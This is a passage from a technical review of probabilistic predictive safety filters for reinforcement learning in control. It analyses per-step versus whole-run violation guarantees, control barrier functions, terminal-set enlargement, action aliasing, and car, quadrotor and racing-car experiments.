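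To use either bound in PMPSC, the engineer has to find the largest possible difference between f and the linear nominal model over the outer region. For a GP, this search is non-convex, and checking corners is not enough. Wabersich and colleagues suggest approximating it with a grid, which again limits the number of states and inputs. The time needed to fit a GP also grows with the cube of the number of measurements, while for Bayesian linear regression it grows linearly. If a linear model describes the machine well, the credible ellipsoid is simpler to calculate with and usually gives a smaller tube. A GP can learn nonlinear dynamics without a formula for them, but as long as the nominal model is linear, PMPSC treats all of the nonlinearity as model error.

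## What the stated probability does and does not cover

If all the assumptions of the PMPSC theorem hold, including the stated noise distribution and a valid model-error set, the state lies within its limits at each step with probability at least p_x. An engineer may also need to know how likely an entire run is to stay within the limits, or how much danger the machine is in now, but p_x does not cover either.

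### One step and a whole run

An episode in the car simulation has 60 steps of 0.1 seconds. At a per-step level of 98%, it may contain up to 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 violations on average. This level doesn't determine the probability of a violation-free episode, and the theorem allows all of the following cases. If violations at different steps were independent, the probability would be 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. If 2% of episodes had a violation at every step and the rest had none, the probability would be 98%. If no episode had more than one violation, the probability would reach zero after 50 steps.

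In the scalar example, large errors tend to cluster because half of each error carries over to the next step. When one error falls outside the PRS, the next also does with probability 13%. About 35% of episodes have no error outside the PRS, slightly more than if errors were independent.

The number of these errors that cause a violation depends on the learner. A learner that knew the sign of each error in advance would have a violation rate of 2% per step. In the version without an input limit, a learner can come close to this rate without this knowledge, because the sign of the current error helps to predict the sign of the next. If it moves the nominal state to 0.73 after a positive error and to −0.73 after a negative one, the violation rate is 1.9%.

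To cover a whole run, the engineer can use the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. To reach 98% over 60 steps, each step may fail with probability 0.02/60, or about 0.00033. The table shows the resulting radius of the PRS in the scalar example, with an exact model.

| 98% guarantee for | Radius, Gaussian noise | Limit on the nominal state | Radius, Chebyshev |
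|---|---|---|---|
| Each step separately | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| All 60 steps (6 seconds) | 0.41 | 0.59 | 6.3 |
| All 36,000 steps (1 hour) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 155 |

With Gaussian noise, a slightly wider tube is enough for a whole-run guarantee because extreme errors are rare and the extra width excludes most of them. For 60 steps, the union bound gives a radius less than 0.01 larger than the exact one. If the engineer knows only the covariance, the Chebyshev radius for 60 steps is more than six times the distance from the centre to the limit, so no nominal state is permitted.

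### Why every controller eventually violates

No tube can extend the guarantee to an unlimited time if the constraint set X is bounded and the noise is independent from step to step with full support, meaning that it falls in any given ball with positive probability. Under these conditions, every controller eventually violates the constraint with probability one.

To prove this, let D be the largest distance between two points of X. Let B₁ and B₂ be two balls in the disturbance space that are more than D apart, and let ε be the smaller of the probabilities that the disturbance w falls in them. The next state is f(x, u) + w, so it lies in X only if w lies in a copy of X shifted by −f(x, u). This copy is too small to intersect both balls, so it misses at least one. Whatever the state and input are, w falls in a missed ball with probability at least ε, which puts the next state outside X. The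 probability of staying in X for K steps is therefore at most (1 − ε)ᴷ, which tends to zero as K grows.

The proof covers nonlinear systems and controllers with memory. The system is certain to leave the safe set eventually, so *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) covers only the probability that it leaves within a finite number of steps.

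The eventual violation may take a very long time to occur. In the scalar example without an input limit, the best controller fails with probability 1.5 × 10⁻²³ per step. At ten steps a second, its first violation would take about 200 trillion years on average. The result holds only for a bounded constraint. If the only limit were x ≤ 1, a controller could keep moving the state away from it and have a positive probability of never crossing it. For the car, a bound on the sideways position is enough, provided that noise with full support acts on that position.

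In continuous time, a controller can react before the state reaches the limit, so safety with probability one is sometimes possible, but it is easy to claim wrongly. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) contains a theorem about a function h that is non-negative exactly on the safe set. According to the theorem, the state stays safe forever with probability one if the average rate of change of h is always at least −h. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem with a toy example.

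Suppose, for example, that h is pulled towards zero at exactly the rate −h while white noise of constant strength disturbs it. The condition holds, but h still crosses zero again and again. Another kind of function, the reciprocal barrier function, does give safety with probability one, as So and colleagues also prove. They discuss the part that unbounded inputs play in this result. A filter that acts every 0.1 seconds cannot use this approach because it cannot respond between steps.

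### The probability now

PMPSC's probability is an average over all the noise since time zero. Once the machine is running, the risk given the measured state can be much higher. Suppose the nominal state is 0.73 and the error is 0.4, so the true state is 1.13, which violates the limit of 1. Feedback halves the error, so if the nominal state stays at 0.73, the next state is 0.93 before noise. There is then a 24% chance that the disturbance exceeds 0.07 and causes another violation.

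| Current error | Probability of a violation at the next step, with z = 0.73 |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.01% |
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 4.5% |
| 0.27 | 9% |
| 0.4 | 24% |

These figures are consistent with the theorem, because errors of 0.4 or more occur in fewer than three steps out of 10,000, and averaging the right-hand column over the distribution of errors gives 1%. Given an error of 0.4 at the current step, the violation probability falls to about 6% two steps ahead and 3% three steps ahead.

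In *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025) consider guarantees from time zero inadequate. A low probability of a puncture, calculated before a journey, does not help a driver who has just had one and must fix the tyre. They also see a contradiction in methods that continue from a predicted state. In the scalar example with |u| ≤ 0.3, PMPSC cannot start at x = 1.15, because the first nominal state must equal the measured state and satisfy the tightened limit, but it can continue if noise takes the state to 1.15 later.

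The second objection is weaker than the first. A run that starts at 1.15 is certain to be in danger, but a run that starts near the centre rarely gets there, and the 2% already includes those cases. The puncture argument is harder to answer. The time-zero probability may suit someone responsible for thousands of runs, but a passenger in the car wants the filter to act on the current danger, and PMPSC's constraints do not account for it.

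One remedy is to require the 98% probability to hold at every step, given the current state. This would imply the time-zero guarantee, but it is sometimes impossible when noise is unbounded and inputs are limited. Hewing and colleagues add that this requirement can make a controller too conservative, since a controller can satisfy the original chance constraint even when some predictions made after unlucky disturbances violate it.

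Fiacchini and colleagues keep the measured state and relax the limits instead. Their controller requires

Pr(x(i|k) in γX, given x(k)) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is the permitted probability of a violation, and γ is a factor of at least 1 that enlarges the constraint set. A similar factor enlarges the input set, and the cost function penalises the larger of the two relaxations. In the scalar example with a hard input limit of 0.3, a state of 1.15 can move to 0.85 before noise. One-step noise stays within 0.23 with probability 98%, so the state limit has to grow from 1 to 1.08.

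The resulting guarantee is accurate for the current state, but it applies to the enlarged limit. Fiacchini and colleagues prove that, in expectation, the need to relax the limit vanishes over time. Their proof relies on a cost function that draws the state towards the centre, which a safety filter's cost does not do. The proof would not apply if a learner kept pushing the state outwards.

A guarantee for the whole run limits how often the current risk can become high. In *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, Wang and Gros (2021) bound the probability that the whole trajectory stays within the limits. They base recursive feasibility on the remaining probability of safety, which may rise or fall at each step but is conserved on average.

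Suppose a mission starts with a 2% probability of failure. As it proceeds, the probability of failure given everything observed so far changes, but its expected value remains 2%. Ville's inequality applies to non-negative random processes that do not rise on average, and it bounds the probability that such a process ever exceeds a level λ by its starting value divided by λ. So the current probability of failure exceeds 20% at some point in at most 0.02/0.20 = 10% of missions. PMPSC's per-step guarantee does not bound this fraction.

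### Fresh noise and a fixed model

In the scalar example with a learned model, the 98% level combined a 99% level for the noise with a 99% level for the unknown parameters θ. The noise changes at every step, but the model error stays either within the assumed bound or outside it for the whole run.

The tube contains the error with probability at least 99% at each step, provided the credible set contains θ. Otherwise the guarantee doesn't apply, and the machine might violate its limits at every step. Running the machine longer doesn't reduce this risk. If a manufacturer fits a separate model to each of 1,000 machines, about ten may have model errors outside the bound. If it fits one model and installs it in 1,000 identical machines, there is a 1% probability that the bound is wrong for all of them. The expected number of violations may be the same in both cases, but the second is much worse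 for the manufacturer.

Stating the two levels separately is therefore more informative than stating their product. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner et al., 2025) does this for filters designed from samples of the noise, giving guarantees of the form "with confidence 1 − β in the data, the probability of safety is at least 1 − δ". The PMPSC certificate could similarly be described as 99% confidence in the model and, given a good model, a 99% probability of satisfying the limits at each step.

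Separating model risk from noise risk also allows a smaller tube in a whole-run guarantee, because the model risk counts only once. To reach 98% over 60 steps with 660 measurements, the engineer can allow 1% for the model and 1%/60 per step for the noise, which gives a tube radius of 0.53. Applying the union bound to the combined per-step risk would count the model risk 60 times and, with an equal split between the two risks, give a radius of 0.57.

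### Bounding the probability of leaving within K steps

Another family of safety filters aims at the whole run from the start. These filters use a control barrier function, a function h that is non-negative exactly on the safe set. Without noise, the filter chooses the input nearest to the learned input for which

h(next state) ≥ α h(current state)

with a fixed α between 0 and 1. The value of h can then shrink towards zero but never become negative. The filter looks only one step ahead, so the difficult part is finding an h for which a suitable input always exists.

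With noise, one approach is to require the condition on average, E[h(x(k+1))] ≥ α h(x(k)) given x(k). If h is never larger than M, the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps is at most

1 − αᴷ h(x(0))/M

The probability of staying safe from step k to step K is at least α^(K−k) h(x(k))/M, which can be proved by induction backwards from step K. The bound holds at step K because h/M is at most 1 in the safe set and negative outside. If it holds at step k+1, averaging over the noise and using the condition on h proves it for step k. Cosner and colleagues derive a more general bound from Ville's inequality. Their bound allows an additional constant in the condition and covers the probability of leaving the safe set by more than a given margin.

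The bound can be very loose. In the scalar example, take h = 1 − x², so M = 1. Noise lowers the average of h to 0.99 even at the centre, so α can be at most 0.99. Starting from zero, the bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within 60 steps is then at least 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45%, so no choice of α can certify 2% with this h. Even at α = 0.99, the filter would block any action that moves the average next state further out than the current one. Under the best controller, the true probability of leaving is about 10⁻²¹.

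Mestres and colleagues replace the average with a probability. Their probabilistic control barrier function requires that, from every state in the safe set, some input satisfies

Pr(h(next state) ≥ α h(current state)) ≥ 1 − δ

If the filter always applies such an input, the state remains in the safe set for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴴ. The proof multiplies the probabilities of staying in the set at each step, given that the state has not yet left it. Each factor is at least 1 − δ because the condition holds for every safe state, however the machine reached it. The earlier figure of 0.98⁶⁰ for PMPSC required assuming that the steps were independent, because PMPSC's per-step probability is an average over states.

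For a 98% probability of staying safe over all 60 steps, the per-step violation probability δ must be at most 1 − 0.98^(1/60), or about 0.00034. In the scalar example without an input limit, the filter must then keep the next state, before noise, within 0.66. This gives the learner somewhat more room than a PMPSC tube for the whole run, which limits the nominal state to 0.59.

An input limit reverses the comparison. With |u| ≤ 0.3, the input can move a state at the edge of any bounded interval inwards by at most three standard deviations of the noise. The lowest possible δ is therefore 0.00135, and the guarantee over 60 steps is at most 92%. PMPSC can still reach 98%. A tube radius of 0.41 leaves 0.09 of the input range for the nominal plan, and both limits hold as long as the error stays in the tube. PMPSC does not need a safe input from every state in X, because its guarantee depends only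 on the states that the noise is likely to produce.

To check the condition on h, the filter needs some knowledge of the noise. Let Δh be h(next state) − α h(current state). If only its mean and variance are known, Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's, gives the sufficient condition

E[Δh] ≥ √(Var(Δh) (1 − δ)/δ)

For δ = 0.1, the required margin is 3 standard deviations, compared with 1.3 if Δh is Gaussian. For δ = 0.00034, it is 54 standard deviations, compared with 3.4 in the Gaussian case. Mestres and colleagues give another condition that uses only the mean of Δh and an upper bound on it, and two that use samples.

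In simulation, a four-legged robot walked along a corridor one metre wide, with δ = 0.1 and runs of 20 steps, so the certified probability of staying safe for a whole run was 0.9²⁰, or only 12%. Each filter did much better than this over 400 runs, but a bound that allows 88% of runs to fail has little practical value. On a real robot crossing a slippery, slanted ramp, a filter based on 5,000 recorded steps succeeded in four of five runs, while without it the robot consistently left the safe set. The filter clearly helped, but five runs are far too few to check a probability.

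Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*, obtain much tighter results by building h from linear pieces. For a corridor, h is the distance to the nearer wall. The filter then needs only a quantile of the noise in each wall's direction, much like constraint tightening. They simulated a similar robot with a controller that deliberately steered it towards a wall, in 5,000 runs of 20 steps with known Gaussian noise:

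| Permitted probability of leaving | Measured, filter of Cosner and colleagues | Measured, filter of Teuwen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 3.7% |
| 1% | no feasible input | 0.46% |
| 0.1% | no feasible input | 0.02% |

Most of the remaining gap arises because the filter divides the permitted risk equally between the two walls, while the robot is near only one. With an unknown noise distribution and a permitted probability of 10%, the filter used 108,430 samples, and the robot left the corridor in 3.8% of 500 runs. Teuwen and colleagues also show that estimating the quantile once reduces the confidence only once, whereas re-estimating it at every step adds a chance of failure each time. The model risk in PMPSC counts only once for the same reason.

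Mestres and colleagues report that the filter of Cosner and colleagues missed the prescribed guarantee in their test, but in the table above it was safer than required. The choice of α may explain the difference. Teuwen and colleagues chose α to match the permitted failure probability, while Mestres and colleagues list a single value, 0.01. If they also used that value for this filter, its own bound on the failure probability was 1 − 0.01²⁰, which is practically 100% and so guarantees almost nothing.

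If the state has few variables, an engineer can also compute the whole-run probability directly. Schmid and Lygeros calculate the highest and lowest probabilities, over all policies, of staying in a set. The lowest is useful for judging a finished filter. If the engineer treats the machine and the filter as one system whose input is the learned input, the lowest probability is the probability of a safe run under the worst possible learner. For PMPSC, this system includes both the nominal and true states, which doubles the number of variables on the grid.

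### From violations to accidents

At ten steps a second, a 2% violation rate permits up to 720 violations an hour. Under certification guidance for large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, a limit almost a trillion times smaller.

Catastrophic failure rates and constraint violation rates measure different events. A catastrophic failure typically means the loss of the aircraft, while a constraint violation means that the state has exceeded a limit the engineer set. In the car simulation, slightly exceeding the speed limit of 19.8 m/s counts as a violation but does not cause a crash. The accident rate is the violation rate multiplied by the probability that a violation leads to an accident. That probability depends on how far the state goes beyond the limit, how long it stays there,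 what is nearby, and whether other protection, such as an emergency brake, works.

A chance constraint limits how often the state exceeds the limit but not how far it goes. The engineer can use the distribution of the error to work out how far it is likely to go. Suppose that in the scalar example, with an exact model and the nominal state held at 0.73, damage begins only at x = 1.6. The error must then exceed 0.87, or about 7.5 standard deviations, which happens about once in a billion hours. The filter that permits hundreds of violations an hour would then roughly meet the aviation figure. If damage begins at x = 1, the 98% level is far too low to meet that figure, and the nominal state would have to stay within about 0.12.

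Both calculations depend on the Gaussian distribution being accurate more than seven standard deviations from the mean, where no realistic amount of data could confirm it. With a learned model, the model risk also has to be small enough. Lowering the probability that the credible set excludes θ to one in a billion increases the model part of the tube after 660 measurements from 0.10 to 0.21. Together with the noise part of 0.88, this exceeds the distance from the centre to the limit, so the filter would have no feasible plan.

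## Training a reinforcement learner under the certificate

### From recorded data to a running filter

To train a learner under PMPSC, an engineer starts with a recording of the machine's states and inputs. Wabersich and colleagues turn it into a filter in six steps:

1. Fit the nominal model, A and B, by Bayesian regression.
2. Enclose the credible set in a polytope and compute the model-error set.
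3. Compute PRSs for the noise, one for the state limits and one for the input limits.
4. Compute robust invariant sets for the model error, again one for each group of limits.
5. Add the sets from steps 3 and 4 to obtain the tubes, and tighten the limits.
6. Use the origin alone as the first terminal set.

The engineer has to fix the feedback gain K before step 3, because both kinds of set depend on it. The engineer also chooses the prior, the noise level, the outer region and how to split the risk between model and noise, although Wabersich and colleagues describe the procedure as automated. If step 5 leaves no room for the nominal state, the engineer can collect more data or accept a lower probability level.

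In the scalar example with 660 measurements, the tube of radius 0.40 limits the nominal state to 0.60. If the input limit is |u| ≤ 0.3, the correction takes up 0.20 of it, so the nominal input must stay within 0.10.

Every training episode must begin at a state from which the filter can find a plan.

### Enlarging the terminal set

A terminal set that contains only the origin is easy to find but restrictive. Suppose the horizon in the scalar example is N = 3. After the first planned move, two moves of at most 0.10 each remain to bring the nominal state back to zero. A nominal state that starts at zero can therefore never go beyond 0.20, although the tightened limit is 0.60.

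Wabersich and colleagues enlarge the terminal set using the nominal states from all of the filter's successful plans so far. They form the convex hull of these states (the smallest convex set that contains them) and add it to the old terminal set. In the example, a learner that pushes outwards produces plans that contain every value from 0 to 0.20. Once this interval is the terminal set, the nominal state can reach 0.40, because two moves bring it back to 0.20. One more enlargement lets the state reach 0.60, and the short horizon no longer restricts the learner on that side.

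The enlarged set has to be invariant, or the proof of recursive feasibility fails. Take two nominal states z₁ and z₂ from old plans, with planned inputs v₁ and v₂, and any point between them:

z = λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂, with λ between 0 and 1

Apply the same mixture of the inputs, λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂. The nominal model is linear, so the next state is

λ(Az₁ + Bv₁) + (1 − λ)(Az₂ + Bv₂)

This is a mixture of the next states in the two plans, so it lies in the convex hull. The mixed state and input also satisfy the tightened limits, because those limits are convex. The same argument works for mixtures of more than two states.

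A plan contains no input for its last state, so the terminal controller supplies one. This input keeps the next state in the old terminal set, which may lie partly outside the hull. A mixture of that next state with one from the hull may then lie in neither set, and the proof by Wabersich and colleagues does not cover this case. Taking the convex hull of the plans and the old terminal set together solves this problem. If the old terminal set is the origin, the problem does not arise because every plan ends there.

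The new terminal set contains the old one, so the filter can switch to it during a run without losing its current plan. But if an engineer refits A and B, the stored plans still follow the old model, so the engineer has to discard them and start again from a set that is invariant under the new model.

The number of stored states also grows quickly. With a horizon of 30, one episode of 60 steps adds 1,860 nominal states, and a simple way of including the hull in the optimisation adds one unknown per state. The problem for the six-state car has about 250 unknowns without these additions. Keeping a few complete plans is enough for invariance and takes much less computation.

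The idea comes from the 2018 robust filter. In a version of the spring example with a horizon of 10, Wabersich and Zeilinger started from the origin, and the terminal set covered a significant part of the state space after 115 steps.

### The system that the learner controls

A learner trained under a filter controls the machine through that filter. The way this combined system responds to inputs changes abruptly where the filter begins to intervene. Wabersich and colleagues warn that this added nonlinearity can slow learning.

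PMPSC complicates training further because its response depends on the stored nominal state as well as the measured one. Suppose the measured state in the scalar example is 0.3 and the learner proposes 0.1. If the nominal state is also 0.3, the filter applies 0.1. If the nominal state is 0.1, the error is 0.2 and the correction is −0.1, so the largest input the filter can apply is zero. A learner that observes only the measured state cannot account for this difference. The engineer can avoid the problem by including the nominal state in the learner's observations. Doing so does not affect the certificate, which holds for any learner.

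The filter also complicates training by mapping many proposals to the same applied input. When both states are 0.3, it changes every proposal above 0.1 to 0.1. Proposals of 0.2 and 2 then earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor the more moderate one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing and studies its effect on two ways of training.

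One way to train a reinforcement learner with a safety filter is to treat the filter as part of the environment. The learning algorithm is unchanged, but its critic, a learned estimate of future reward, has to learn from experience that proposals are equivalent when the filter turns them into the same applied input. The alternative is to treat the filter as the last layer of the policy and differentiate through it. This is possible for PMPSC because, as Wabersich and colleagues point out, the derivatives of the applied input with respect to the learned input can be computed. They also point out that the applied input is continuous in the measured state and the learned input, which many policy search methods assume when they adjust a policy in small steps.

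Differentiating through the filter gives an exact derivative, but where the filter intervenes, that derivative is zero in the directions the filter blocks. In the scalar example, the derivative of the applied input with respect to the learned input is 1 below 0.1 and 0 above it, so a policy that proposes 2 receives no signal to change.

A penalty on the correction restores the signal. Wabersich and colleagues suggest adding to the learner's cost a term of the form

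(u − u_L)ᵀ R_S (u − u_L)

where u is the applied input and R_S is a positive definite weight matrix. With a weight of 1, a proposal of 0.2 costs 0.01 and a proposal of 2 costs 3.61, so the learner has a reason to move towards the permitted range before it reaches it.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable value is the same for both ways of training. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the learner differentiated through the filter. With suitable remedies, including a penalty, differentiating through the filter matched or outperformed treating it as part of the environment on a range of tasks. For a first implementation, treating the filter as part of the environment and adding the penalty seems simpler, since it works with any learning algorithm.

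### When filtering does not reduce the best performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner trained with a perfect filter can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy, even though the filter blocks some inputs. Safety here means that, with probability exactly one, the state never enters a set of failure states.

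Let Ω* be the largest set of non-failure states in which some policy can keep the system forever. An action is safe in a state of Ω* if every possible next state is also in Ω*. A perfect filter leaves each safe action unchanged and replaces each unsafe action with a safe one. The theorem has four conditions:

- Ω* is non-empty and closed, and the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities satisfy standard measurability conditions.
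- Every training episode starts in Ω*.
- The transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists, is measurable and does not change over time.

Under these conditions, the system stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever the learner proposes. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with discounted, bounded rewards also converges with the filter in place. If a policy's value is within ε of the optimum for the filtered system, then running that policy through the same filter on the original system achieves a value within ε of the best safe policy's.

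The last claim follows from the definition of a perfect filter. Such a filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and lets only safe actions reach the machine, so the filtered system can achieve exactly what safe policies can.

The theorem does not apply to PMPSC with Gaussian noise and a bounded state constraint, because no bounded set can contain the state forever and Ω* is therefore empty. PMPSC is also not a perfect filter, since it rejects some inputs that would satisfy the chance constraints. In the scalar example with an exact model and no input limit, it keeps the average state at or below 0.73. A controller that cancels each disturbance completely could hold an average of 0.79 while violating the limit in less than 2% of steps.

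If the engineer fixes the tubes and the terminal set and includes the nominal state in the system's state, the filtered system's dynamics do not change over time. An algorithm that converges on problems with fixed dynamics then also converges here, to the best policy the filter allows. Enlarging the terminal set or refitting the model changes the learning problem, so frequent updates could disrupt convergence even when they are safe.

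Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on two driving tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated benchmarks. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the simulated car came to a safe stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task, each lasting 100,000 steps in one task and 150,000 in the other. The other filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered baseline. Final rewards with both filters matched or exceeded those of the baselines. These results agree with the theorem but do not test it closely, because neither filter was perfect.

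### The simulated car

Wabersich and colleagues demonstrate PMPSC on a simulated car that must follow a winding reference path on a narrow road. The car has six state variables: two position coordinates, heading, speed, steering angle and acceleration. The inputs are the desired steering angle and acceleration, which the car follows with a short lag.

The car's centre must stay within 1 m of the middle of the road. Speed, steering angle, acceleration and both inputs also have limits. The tube, computed at the 98% level from the 30-second recording, tightens the sideways limit to 0.87 m for the nominal car. The filter plans 30 steps, or three seconds, ahead. Each plan must end with the car in the middle of the road, pointing straight ahead and neither steering nor accelerating.

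The learner tunes a linear control law by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the costs of earlier episodes and uses it to choose the next parameters, balancing promising regions against unexplored ones. The cost of each 60-step episode is the sum of squared deviations from the reference path and squared learned inputs. It includes no penalty for leaving the road or for the filter's corrections.

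Wabersich and colleagues plot the first 30 learning episodes with and without the filter. The car left the road in a significant number of episodes without the filter and in none with it. The filter made large corrections in the first episode and far fewer after 30 episodes, when the learner had found parameters that rarely needed correction.

On average over 100 repetitions of the learning experiment, the learner with the filter converged slightly more slowly and ended with a slightly higher cost. Part of this difference may be because the unfiltered learner could reduce its cost by crossing the edge of the road, while the filtered learner had to stay on it. The correction penalty might have sped up learning, but the experiment did not include it.

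The simulation does not test the 98% figure. Wabersich and colleagues do not report a violation rate, and the certificate would permit an average of up to 36 violations in the 1,800 steps of 30 episodes. The absence of road departures therefore suggests that the filter was more cautious than required with this learner. This evidence is weak, because 30 episodes without a departure are statistically compatible with a departure in about one episode in ten. All 30 also appear to share one recording and one model, so they provide almost no evidence about how often the credible set misses the true parameters.

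A more basic problem is that the credible set is valid only if some linear model describes the car exactly, and the car is nonlinear. Schoellig and colleagues note that Bayesian linear regression is overconfident when the form chosen for the model does not fit the system.

For the car, the resulting error can be large. A linear model has one coefficient for the effect of heading on sideways position, but the true effect is proportional to speed. At a heading of 0.1 radians, the car moves sideways by 0.10 m per step at 10 m/s and by 0.15 m at 15 m/s, so a model that is right at 10 m/s is wrong by 0.05 m at 15 m/s. That is five times the standard deviation of the noise and more than a third of the 0.13 m by which the tube tightens the road limit. More data would not remove this error, but it would shrink the credible set, so the filter would allow for less model uncertainty. The certificate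 therefore does not strictly hold for this car, and the clean episodes show only that the filter worked in practice.

The printed speed limit of 19.97 m/s is probably a misprint, and two other printed limits are also unreliable. The limit on the desired steering angle stays at 1.39 radians, although with the printed gain and noise level it should fall by at least 0.2. The acceleration range shrinks by 1.56 m/s² at the top and 1.03 at the bottom, whereas a tube centred on zero would shrink it equally at both ends. These errors may affect only the text and not the simulation, but anyone repeating the experiment should recompute the limits.

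### A quadrotor

Hardware tests of predictive filters have used simpler certificates than PMPSC. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) studied a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0, tasked with flying a figure of eight. The permitted region was slightly smaller than the figure, so the learner could not follow the figure exactly without leaving the region.

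The experiment compared ordinary training with training that used the filter in three ways. The filter corrected every action, the reward included a penalty on the squared correction, and episodes began only at states from which the filter could find a plan. The reinforcement learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation, which is widely used. In simulation, the filter planned 20 steps ahead at 50 steps a second. The table gives average results over five training runs and 100 starting states. The maximum possible return is 250.

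| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

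The filter almost eliminated violations during training and had little effect on the final return (214.1 against 210.3 for the best unfiltered training, with standard deviations of about 14). With a low weight on the correction penalty, the policy learned to depend on the filter, and its return collapsed when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off (third column). A weight of 10 largely prevented this while reducing the return only slightly. All policies violated the limits without the filter, so the filter is still needed when the penalty is used.

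The fastest unfiltered learner needed 1.8 times as many training steps as the fastest filtered one to pass a return of 200. The filter saved flying time but not computing time, because each filtered step took about five times as long to compute. This trade is worthwhile on a physical machine, where interactions are slow and crashes are expensive.

For the real flights, the policies were trained in simulation and then each flown five times with the filter. The filter used a linear model with six states and two inputs and planned 10 steps ahead at 25 steps a second. Filtered training with a correction weight of 1 achieved an average return of 316.1 out of 375. This was well above the 263.5 from ordinary training without a violation penalty, but only slightly above the 311.7 with one. The reported results for the real flights cover return and smoothness but not violation rate.

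The filter was designed to give a robust guarantee, not a probabilistic one, so it needed a bound on the difference between the true and predicted next state. In the recorded flights, this difference reached 0.127, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues treated the largest values as outliers and used the mean plus three standard deviations, 0.052, as the bound. They also let the filter exceed the state limits, with a penalty, so that the optimisation always had a solution. Both choices are sensible engineering, but they invalidate the robust guarantee. They don't provide a probabilistic guarantee either, because nobody calculated how errors beyond the bound affect the probability of a violation.

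### Miniature racing cars

In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) tested a filter on a 1:28 scale car on a track 0.80 m wide. The car raced near the limit of its tyres' grip, so the filter used a nonlinear model that included tyre forces. It planned 60 steps ahead at 80 steps a second, a horizon of 0.75 seconds. Its objective also included a low-weight penalty on rapid input changes to reduce jerky corrections at the edge of the track.

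In one experiment, a person drove the car with a joystick and deliberately failed to steer around corners or swerved towards the wall. The filter took over steering and throttle when necessary and kept the car on the track for the whole recorded lap.

In the other experiment, a neural network learned to race by imitating an expert controller. The network drove the real car, the expert controller computed the action it would have taken in each state the car had visited, and the network trained on those actions before driving again. The filter protected the car while the network drove and while the car stopped for retraining. It intervened often in the first episode. After a few rounds of training, it made almost no major interventions, and the car followed a line close to the expert's. Unlike the quadrotor study, this experiment used the filter to make learning safe on the physical machine.

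The filter had no formal guarantee on the real car. Its predictions assumed an exact model and no disturbances, and the track limits and terminal constraint were soft. The terminal set was an ellipsoid around steady driving along the centre line, computed for 21 track curvatures. Tearle and colleagues searched for states that violated the set's invariance, starting from 1,000 random points, and found none. This search can miss violations, and the invariance covers only sections of constant curvature, not the transitions between them. Tearle and colleagues considered this adequate in practice and did not report how often the car left the track over many laps.

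*Chronos and CRS* (2022) describes a miniature car and an open software framework for it, and includes a racing filter of the same design. This second implementation ran in simulation and on hardware, but it also plans with a model that has no disturbance term, so it provides no probabilistic guarantee.

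## Nonlinear dynamics and neural-network models

The racing filters planned with a nonlinear tyre model but had no formal guarantee. PMPSC has a guarantee, but it plans with a linear model and therefore treats all nonlinearity as model error. Planning with a nonlinear model while still certifying a probability requires a different way to bound the distance between the true and nominal states.

### Why one precomputed set is not enough

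In a linear system, subtracting the nominal dynamics from the real ones removes the planned input, so the error follows the same equation under every plan. If the dynamics are nonlinear and both states receive the same input u, the error follows

e(k+1) = f(z(k) + e(k), u(k)) − f(z(k), u(k)) + w(k)

The difference between the two values of f depends on the states the plan passes through. In the simulated car, for example, the sideways effect of a heading error is proportional to speed, so a faster plan leads to larger sideways errors.

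A nonlinear variant of the scalar example shows the effect on the certificate:

x(k+1) = g(x(k)) + u(k) + w(k)

The noise again has a standard deviation of 0.1. The slope of g, which may already include a stabilising feedback, is 0.5 in some regions and 0.8 in others. While the plan stays where the slope is 0.5, the PRS of radius 0.27 contains the error with probability 98%, as before. Where the slope is 0.8, errors decay more slowly and their standard deviation grows from 0.115 to 0.167, so the same interval contains the error with probability only 89%.

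The learner makes this worse because, unlike in the linear case, it can influence the error by steering the system into the region with slope 0.8 whenever the error happens to be large. The distribution of the error then depends on the learner, which the engineer does not know in advance.

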